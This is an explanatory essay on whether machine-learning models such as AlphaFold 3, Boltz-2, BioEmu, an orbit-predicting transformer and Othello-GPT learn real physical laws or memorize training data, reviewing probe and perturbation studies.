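A protein's shape can depend on what it binds to, but AlphaFold 2's input contains no metal ions or drugs. Sometimes this does no harm. For one protein in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion that was not in the input. Jumper and colleagues explain that training pushes the network towards the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and proteins of this kind appear there with their zinc. AlphaFold 2 is much weaker on proteins whose shape comes almost entirely from the other chains around them.

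Supplying the partner can help. *Multi-state Structure Prediction of G Protein-Coupled Receptor Proteins via Prompting on AlphaFold* (2026) studies receptors that have an active and an inactive shape, and gets the active one by adding a small version of the protein that such a receptor activates. Somebody must already know that there is a second shape and which partner goes with it.

Some proteins can refold from one shape into a very different one. *Memorization bias impacts modeling of alternative conformational states* reports a test of several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on such proteins, for which one shape had been available for training. Together, the versions made more than 280,000 predictions, which included the other shape for only 35% of the proteins.

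When AlphaFold 2 outputs only one of a protein's shapes, its network may still contain information about the other. *Predicting the alternative conformation of a known protein structure*, from November 2026, examined 20 two-shape proteins and found information about the alternative shape in AlphaFold 2's internal distance predictions. For such proteins, part of the difficulty comes from reducing those predictions to one set of coordinates. Brian Cantwell Smith objected to a similar reduction, of everything a network has computed to a single tag.

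### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. The rigid triangle used for an amino acid doesn't suit most of these, so Abramson and colleagues dropped the triangles and had the network place individual atoms. They also dropped the built-in rotational symmetry and trained on randomly rotated examples instead.

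The new method is diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to the atoms' measured positions, and the network learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. Different starting points can give different answers, so AlphaFold 3 isn't limited to one structure per protein.

This made AlphaFold much more widely useful. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard test of placing small molecules on proteins, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 ångströms of the measured position 80.5% of the time, and 93.2% when it was given the location of the binding pocket. A leading physics-based program reaches about 60% when given the same location.

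The change also caused AlphaFold 3 to predict structure where there was none. A diffusion model produces sharp, plausible detail even where its predictions are uncertain, so disordered stretches came out as compact folds instead of ribbons. The developers reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, which trained the new network to reproduce the ribbons that had been a side effect of the old design. They also changed the ranking of finished predictions to favour those with more exposed surface.

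Gopalan and Narayanan tested AlphaFold 3 on 72 mostly disordered proteins. They counted a residue as ordered if its confidence score was above 70, and compared the results with the DisProt database. The two disagreed for 32% of residues. This includes 10% that can fold under some conditions, and they call the other 22% hallucinations. The 22% figure overstates how often AlphaFold 3 wrongly predicts structure, because it also includes residues with low scores that DisProt doesn't list as disordered. Experimenters often study only one region of a protein, so some of those residues may be disordered.

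Mirror-image errors are another weakness. On the small-molecule test, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere, even though the input gave the correct handedness and the ranking penalized errors. AlphaFold 2 didn't predict small molecules, so there is no direct comparison to show whether removing the triangles caused these errors.

AlphaFold 3 accepts a protein's binding partners as input, but including them does not always have the right effect on the predicted shape. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when empty and closed when a drug is bound. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without the drug.

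### Ruining the binding site

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, respond to changes that should stop a molecule from binding. The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in the enzyme's binding pocket help to hold it.

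The researchers picked the 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP and made three versions of the protein with all 11 replaced. One version changed them to glycine, which removed the side chains that held the ATP. Another changed them to phenylalanine, which filled the pocket with bulky, oily rings. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. The researchers also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

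| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | In the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Fully in the pocket in two models, shifted but still close in the others |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | In the original site, often overlapping other atoms |

The glycine test is much weaker evidence against the models than the other two tests, because ATP was also bound 42% of the time in the simulations. The simulations are approximate too, and laboratory measurements on the altered proteins would be better evidence, but a precise simulation isn't needed to rule out a structure with two atoms in the same place.

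CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the team repeated the tests on MEK1, an enzyme whose structure with the tested inhibitor was not. Three models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place throughout, and the fourth misplaced it even in the original protein. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-molecule pairs. Among predictions with confidence above 80, it put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in 78% of the original proteins and in 42 to 52% of the altered ones. The alterations had some effect, but more than half of the correct placements remained, and a high confidence score was little help in identifying which of them should have changed.

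Changing the small molecule gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In simulation, the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after the first methyl group and 6% after the second. Boltz-1 kept even the fully altered sugar close to its original place. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, although in their simulations the glucose usually stayed bound at that point. When they replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, while the other two models' predictions barely changed.

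### Memory, relatives or physics

Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because a search for relatives of the altered CDK2 probably returns the same sequences and structures as before, all with intact pockets. Evolution makes related sequences good evidence about natural proteins, but evolution didn't produce this protein's 11 deliberately damaging changes. If they are right, the assumption that makes AlphaFold accurate on ordinary proteins also makes it insensitive to these changes.

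Leaving out related sequences and structures is not an easy remedy. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, from October 2026, reports that without them AlphaFold 3 misfolded whole proteins, with errors above 17 ångströms. Chai-1 and Boltz-2 still got the overall fold right but often made substantial errors in the pocket or the small molecule. Biohub's new predictor, ESMFold2 (2026), uses a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Such a model can store much of the evidence from evolution in advance and may depend less on a search for related sequences. Only a similar test could show whether it responds better to a ruined pocket.

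*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) takes the altered-site results as a sign that these models interpolate within their training data and do not adequately capture physics. The most detailed evidence against this view comes from Hasyim's *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), which examines Boltz-2. Hasyim developed a way to find shapes that the model generates too rarely to appear in ordinary use, and compared many of them with experiments and with energies from conventional physics software.

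Some of the results are hard to explain by memorization alone. The protein EF-Tu has an open and a compact form, both in the training data. Boltz-2 connected them through a half-open form that was not in the training data. One of two physics programs found an energy minimum there, but the other did not. In another case, a molecule can bind to the enzyme p38α at two sites. Boltz-2 placed it at one site when it was alone and at the other when a second drug occupied the first. Both arrangements match measured structures, but those structures were in the training data.

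Hasyim also found that Boltz-2 typically got the handedness wrong at five of the eleven handed centres in an antibiotic called aurodox, and that its accuracy at eight of them was close to chance. Boltz-2 has an optional correction for such errors, which Hasyim left off to study what the network itself had learned. A mix of memorization and some physics explains Boltz-2's results in both sets of tests better than either alone. Planetary orbits, which follow a simple and known law, are an easier case for examining whether accurate prediction can ever show that a model has learned physical laws.

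Developers can also reply that newer models are better. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Alphabet, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of generalization to new protein-molecule pairs. That is a large gain on a task that matters for finding drugs, but it doesn't show what the system would predict for a pocket full of phenylalanine.

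### Predicting many shapes

The traditional way to study a moving protein is to simulate its atoms in steps of about a femtosecond. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* points out that simulating one millisecond takes $10^{12}$ steps. BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, is a diffusion model that learned from more than 200 milliseconds of such simulations and from measurements of how stable proteins are. It generates thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor, and each shape is meant to appear in proportion to how often the protein takes it.

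*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* gives BioEmu's accuracy as about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a measure of energy. Energy differences determine how common two shapes are relative to each other:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{\Delta G/RT}$$

At room temperature $RT$ is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the ratio by a factor of about 5.4. BioEmu could predict an 84% to 16% split for a protein that divides its time equally between two shapes. This is accurate enough to show that both shapes matter. The error figure applies only to proteins like those in BioEmu's training data, and only to differences between stable shapes and the effects of single mutations on stability.

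Models designed mainly to predict measured structures do far worse at this. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Hasyim found that Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded state, an error of about 6 kilocalories per mole. The measured structure of EF-Tu bound to the molecule GDP is open, but Boltz-2 almost always generates a closed one. The open structures it does generate are accurate, so the model can produce the right shape and still be badly wrong about how common it is.

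BioEmu also did better than several other systems that generate multiple shapes in examples from *DyProL* (2026), a study of proteins that bind DNA or RNA. For one protein, it produced the bound shape, the unbound shape and some in between, while another system, AlphaFlow, produced mostly the bound one. In the 2024 blind contest, however, predictions of multiple shapes were generally poor unless a similar structure was already available, though there were few proteins to judge by.

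There are few new test cases, so it is hard to tell whether a model predicted a protein's shapes or memorized them. *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz‑2 via Pair Representation Scaling*, from August 2026, assembled 86 proteins with two known shapes. Only 23 had structures newer than AlphaFold 3's training data, and only 13 had structures newer than Boltz-2's.

BioEmu replaces the assumption of one shape with a weighted collection of shapes, but it treats the protein as a single, isolated chain. A biologist could use it to look for an open and a closed form of cereblon, but would need a model that includes the drug to find out how a drug changes the balance between them.

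## Planetary orbits: design choices that decide which physics a model learns

Nobody can write the physics of a protein's binding pocket on one line, which makes it hard to test whether AlphaFold 3 has learned it. The physics of a planet and its star does fit on one line. Two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Before Isaac Newton found this law, Johannes Kepler had worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Kepler's rules predict a planet's position very well but give no cause for the motion. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also covers falling apples and tides.

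*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

### Ten million solar systems

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' slight pull on one another. The simulation recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones, using 20 billion tokens, each representing one coordinate of one body.

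The transformer's squared error in predicting positions was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating a planet's last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead. Its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, meaning it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. This is weaker evidence, because planets usually move so little between observations that repeating the last position gives an $R^2$ of about 0.998, going by the errors in the paper.

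### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues started from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method must favour some patterns over others. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour Newtonian patterns when it learns a new task from a few examples. In their *inductive bias probe*, the researchers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on many small invented data sets, then examine how it fills in the cases that each data set left out.

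The simplest version uses a walk along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, in which each move is left, right or stay. The walks "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 walks with the labels of their end positions. They do this for 100 data sets. Write $\phi(x)$ for the true state after walk $x$, which is its end position, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction of the model fine-tuned on data set $D$. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB) are

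$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j))\mid \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j))\mid \phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. R-IB is high when walks that end in the same place get the same prediction. D-IB is high when walks that end in different places often get different ones. A model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, so the test needs both. Random labels agree half the time anyway, so the researchers rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

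A transformer trained on such walks always ranked a legal move first, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The training objective is probably part of the reason. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a model can predict a legal next move without telling them apart. The transformer was worse at separating positions that allowed the same moves (0.63) than positions that allowed different moves (0.71), and the probe gave a similar result for the board game Othello.

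For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so two predictions will almost never agree exactly. The general version of the probe therefore measures how well the prediction for one input can be used to guess the prediction for another:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

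In the orbit experiment $h$ leaves its input unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared difference, so $\hat I$ is minus the average squared gap between the two predictions. The researchers calculate the same quantity, $I^*$, for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They then sort pairs of inputs into groups with similar oracle scores. For each group $B$, which contains $|B|$ pairs, they average the transformer's score:

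$$\text{IB}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat I(x_i,x_j)$$

The transformer's average did not match the oracle's in every group, as it would have if the transformer generalized like the oracle. After fine-tuning on 100 data sets whose outputs were weighted sums of the true state, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

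### Laws of gravity that leave out distance

Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on gravity directly. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find what law these predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions, calling each one a galaxy.

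| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\,\big(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\big)$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. In the simulations, each planet's mass was at most 0.001 solar masses. If $m_1$ is that mass in solar masses, the formula for galaxy 2 gives 0.540 for every planet, so gravity would be the same everywhere.

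The task was possible with the data provided. When an oracle predicted each force from the forces of the two most similar true states among the training examples, the same software recovered Newton's law in all five samples. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, rather than one heavy star and light planets, also failed, producing a force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. This wording is slightly too strong, because the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions and only the choice of points changed. Its predictions probably didn't fit any simple formula well, so the software found a different poor fit for each sample.

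Language models also gave mostly poor answers in a smaller test. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Within one solar system the force is a constant divided by $r^2$, so anyone who thinks of Newton's law can calculate the rest from one value. In one prompt, the force on the planet at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ is $2.908\times10^{-5}$. The squared distance is 728.3, which makes the constant about 0.0212. At the last position, $(-20.28, -15.66)$, the squared distance is 656.5, so the force must be about $3.23\times10^{-5}$. These models are from the first half of 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026.

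### Seven thousand unrelated places

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the trouble to the way the transformer received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range from 50 astronomical units (AU) on one side of the sun to 50 AU on the other into 7,000 bins for each coordinate. One AU is the distance from the earth to the sun. A coordinate $x$ goes into bin

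$$k=\left\lfloor\left(\frac{x}{50}+1\right)\frac{7000}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each bin is about 0.0143 AU wide, or 2.1 million kilometres. For $x=1.00$ the formula gives $1.02\times3500=3570$. For $x=1.02$ it gives 3571.4, which rounds down to 3571. A planet near Neptune's distance, at $x=30$, goes into bin 5600.

The transformer doesn't receive the number 3570. It looks up a list of 768 numbers that belongs to that bin, called the bin's embedding, and before training these numbers are random. If each has variance $s^2$ and they are independent, the expected squared distance between the embeddings of any two different bins $a$ and $b$ is

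$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_a-E_b\|^2=2\times768\times s^2$$

Before training, the network relates bins 3570 and 3571 in the same way as bins 3570 and 5600, so nothing in it marks 1.00 and 1.02 as neighbours. The training objective does little directly to teach this, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct bin. A model that is wrong by one bin gets the same penalty as one that is wrong by 2,000. As in ImageNet, the answers are a list of separate labels, although positions, unlike nouns, have a natural order.

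Training can still make the embeddings of neighbouring bins more similar, since those bins occur in similar sequences. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released. A weighted sum of each embedding's numbers predicted the true coordinate with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. If every bin counts equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the predicted coordinates, it appeared as four blurred clumps.

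Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call this poor map a "deal breaker" because a model that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. The transformer predicted the next position very accurately, so its later layers must have made good use of the bins somehow, and the map may exist in a form that no weighted sum can recover, a possibility they acknowledge.

They studied the effect of binning more systematically on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line. For $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the map followed

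$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Making the embeddings longer than eight numbers hardly helped. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the training set approached 100 million tokens, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. But having fewer bins makes each one wider, so predictions are coarser.

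### Continuous coordinates and noise

Liu and colleagues first removed the bins. They simulated single planets around a fixed sun, with 100 positions per orbit, and gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They trained it to output the next position as a pair of numbers too, minimizing the squared distance to the true position. With this design, 1.00 and 1.02 are close together from the start, and a small error is penalized less than a large one.

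Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. The likely reason is that small errors build up when a model makes a long forecast by using its own predictions as new inputs. In Liu and colleagues' first attempts, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this build-up by moving each prediction to the centre of a bin and keeping it inside the range the bins cover.

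Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training but keep the true next position as the target:

$$L=\sum_{i}\big\|\,\vec r_{i+1}-f_\theta(\vec r_i+\sigma\vec\epsilon_i,\;\ldots,\;\vec r_0+\sigma\vec\epsilon_0)\big\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the transformer, $\vec\epsilon_i$ is noise drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The transformer learns to predict the right position from slightly wrong ones, as it must in a long forecast. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 worked best for orbits whose average radius was between roughly 0.5 and 2. With $\sigma$ tuned, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could lose to bins when there was plenty of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had found.

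These two changes made the forecasts better, but a probe could still recover the force only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

### Why two positions can be enough

The third change was to limit how much of the past the transformer receives, known as its context. Newton's second law concerns acceleration, which is the change in velocity, and velocity is itself a change in position. Suppose a planet is at $\vec r_i$ now, was at $\vec r_{i-1}$ a short time $\Delta t$ ago, and will be at $\vec r_{i+1}$ after another $\Delta t$. With velocity $\vec v_i$ and acceleration $\vec a_i$,

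$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx\vec r_i+\vec v_i\,\Delta t+\tfrac12\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2,\qquad \vec r_{i-1}\approx\vec r_i-\vec v_i\,\Delta t+\tfrac12\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

Adding the two equations removes the velocity. Gravity from a star of mass $M$ gives an acceleration of $-GM\,\vec r_i/\|\vec r_i\|^3$, so

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\vec r_i}{\|\vec r_i\|^3}$$

The part $2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}$ continues the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. The formula uses no position earlier than $\vec r_{i-1}$.

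Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1 with $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, the values Liu and colleagues used. The planet is at $(1, 0)$ and was at $(0.9801, -0.1987)$ one time step earlier. Moving in a straight line at constant speed would take it to $(1.0199, 0.1987)$. Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives $(0.9799, 0.1987)$, very close to the true next position of $(0.9801, 0.1987)$.

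A transformer with a context of two positions has enough information to compute a Newtonian step, but no long stretch of orbit to fit a curve to. The short context prevents the distant past from directly affecting a prediction, as it can in transformers with contexts of 1,000 positions or more, which are common.

This assumption depends on details of the data. Liu and colleagues used $GM=1$ for every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' main simulations, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and a model needs three positions to work out a star's mass from how sharply the planet's path has already bent. The time steps also have to be short. Half of Vafa and colleagues' sequences used six-month steps, in which a planet like the earth would move to the opposite side of its star. The formula would then put the earth almost 7 AU from the sun. Six months is a short step for a planet as slow as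 Neptune. Liu and colleagues list their use of a single time step as a limitation.

### Two true descriptions

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and used linear (weighted-sum) probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set was the force's magnitude and components. The other described the ellipse by half its length, half its width, and an arrow along its long axis that gets longer as the ellipse becomes more elongated.

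| | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force, $R^2$ of probe | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse, $R^2$ of probe | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | higher | lower |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. In their interpretation, the Newtonian network calculates the force and uses it to predict the next position, while the Keplerian network fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along it.

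It makes sense that the Keplerian network forecasts better. If each position has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part of the Newtonian step, $2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}$, has an error of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sigma\approx2.2\sigma$ in each coordinate, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of their errors.

The ellipse is also a correct description. For one planet and one star, the ellipse follows from Newton's law, and the current position and velocity are enough to calculate it. Half its length, $a$, for example, is given by

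$$\frac1a=\frac{2}{\|\vec r\|}-\frac{\|\vec v\|^2}{GM}$$

When the star's mass is fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position. Both networks therefore had enough information to compute both sets of quantities, and the probes measured which set was easier to read off.

Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter and the Newtonian one as a physicist. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a better comparison, between a network that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky by fitting smooth curves to past observations and one that first works out where Earth and Mars are on their orbits. It argues that Kepler gained real understanding by deriving the observations from a compact geometric model. A network that represents the length and width of an ellipse has more in common with Kepler than with the network that fits smooth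 curves. Liu takes a milder view in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* than in the joint paper, pointing out that people can predict a ball's flight without Newton's equations.

The two descriptions make different predictions in new situations. If a second star passes by, the planet leaves its ellipse, but Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would predict such cases better, but they did not test this. Their network could not have learned how gravity depends on the star's mass, because the mass never changed.

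### What the probes can show

High probe scores for the force are weaker evidence than they appear. Rearranging the formula for a Newtonian step gives the acceleration as

$$\vec a_i\approx\frac{\vec r_{i+1}-2\vec r_i+\vec r_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. The short-context network takes two of them as input and outputs the third. A probe could therefore recover the components of the force from any network that predicts well and keeps its inputs available, however it makes the prediction. The size of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's high score for size is better evidence. A stronger test would be to alter the activity that encodes the force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly, but Liu and colleagues used only probes.

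*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows that probes can miss errors in how a model predicts change. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planning program a perfect description of the current state but added errors to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes still recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 1, but the program got worse at its task. They also tested three kinds of world model that learn to control simple simulated machines. None of them succeeded by modelling the machine's motion faithfully.

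Probes also test only for quantities that researchers think of, and there are ways to predict motion besides Kepler's and Newton's. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that transformers trained on a simple oscillator (such as a weight on a spring) compute a matrix exponential. This standard method solves the equation of motion exactly to get from one state to the next, without calculating a force at each step. A researcher who probed only for forces and the shape of the whole curve could miss it.

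### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the original negative result. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity, leaving the transformer unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw coordinates. When they instead fine-tuned the whole transformer to predict forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation fell to 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the sun repelled the planet.

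They conclude that the transformer had learned a good deal of physics and that fine-tuning overwrote it. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the network's activity, but the star's mass did not. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but it fits the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues report fine-tuning the model that produced them on 9,000 systems with stars of many masses.

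The physics that Internò and colleagues recovered was also incomplete. Their probe had a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimate of the force's strength for Uranus was off by about 70%. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a best formula of $0.1/r^2$ plus nested sines. A simpler candidate was $1/(1/r+1.16)$, in which gravity gets stronger with distance.

The two findings are compatible, because a transformer can contain information about forces without relying on it when it learns a new task, and Vafa and colleagues designed their probe to test how a model learns. Internò and colleagues sensibly advise scientists who want to use such a model to try a simple readout before retraining the whole network. They also found a partial force law in a transformer with none of Liu and colleagues' three changes, which counts against the idea that bins make it impossible to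 represent gravity.

### Keeping the bins and adding physics

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and added other assumptions. In one version, they trained the transformer to report the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. For relative position $(r_x, r_y)$, relative velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and a constant $\mu$ that depends on the two masses, this is

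$$L_z=\mu\,(r_xv_y-r_yv_x)$$

The expression in brackets is twice the area that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out per unit of time. So training the transformer to output a value that stays constant along each orbit amounts to teaching it Kepler's equal-area rule.

Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU, and the error fell in every run. The transformer didn't use the angular momentum output to make its forecasts, so the extra task must have changed how it predicted positions. It is less clear whether the equal-area rule itself was responsible. When Christou and colleagues replaced angular momentum with a comparable quantity that changes along the orbit, the average error was much higher, at 2.02, but angular momentum gave lower errors in only three of the five runs.

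Forces remained difficult to predict, even though the correct direction is simply toward the star. The best version for this task predicted movements relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how each body's representation changes over time. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, its agreement with the true direction of the force was 0.544 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for the plain transformer after the same fine-tuning. The 0.544 comes from a single training run, and a model that was always off by 57 degrees would get the same score.

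### Choosing a context length without knowing the answer

Liu and colleagues present their three changes as minimal assumptions that don't build the law into the network. That description is fair compared with some earlier work. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. The assumption that the near future depends on the present and the very recent past is much more general, and would also apply to a pendulum or a bouncing ball.

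But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's equation involves acceleration, and they could tell it had worked because they knew which force to probe for. Someone who didn't know the answer would probably choose the usual way, by trying several context lengths and keeping the one that predicted best. In this experiment that was 100, which gave a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses and whose forces were harder to read.

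Liu and colleagues suggest that a more independent "AI physicist" would need to search a network's activity for simple laws by itself. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a system that searches data for laws without a fixed list of candidate terms. It fits smooth functions to the data, calculates how fast they change, and looks for equations that connect these rates. It recovered the inverse-square force and Kepler's equal-area rule from the daily positions of 308 asteroids over 30 years.

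This is good evidence that a program can find Newton's law without a person first specifying its form. The system still assumes that the law is an equation about rates of change, which was how Newton described motion. The data also depended partly on Newton's work, because the positions came from ephemerides, tables that astronomers normally calculate by using his law of gravity to fit orbits to observations.

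## Othello: how the description of the board decides what researchers find

In the board game Othello, describing each square as black, white or empty is accurate, but it led researchers to a wrong conclusion about how a network stored the board. This obvious description seemed to be the only candidate for what to look for inside the network, whereas Kepler and Newton had supplied two good candidates for planetary orbits.

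Othello has 64 squares and starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players take turns adding a disc. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. For example, Black can open at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 becomes black. One move can turn over discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some work.

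### A network that receives only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model read a list of squares in the order they were played and predicted the next one. It received no rules, colours or board. As with the 7,000 bins in the orbit experiment, each square began as its own list of random numbers, so nothing marked B4 and C4 as neighbours.

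After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29% for probes trained on an untrained network. A more flexible, non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the layer where it did best, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

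They also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The probe had clearly found something that affected the network's predictions, although its labels did not describe it quite accurately.

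### Mine and yours

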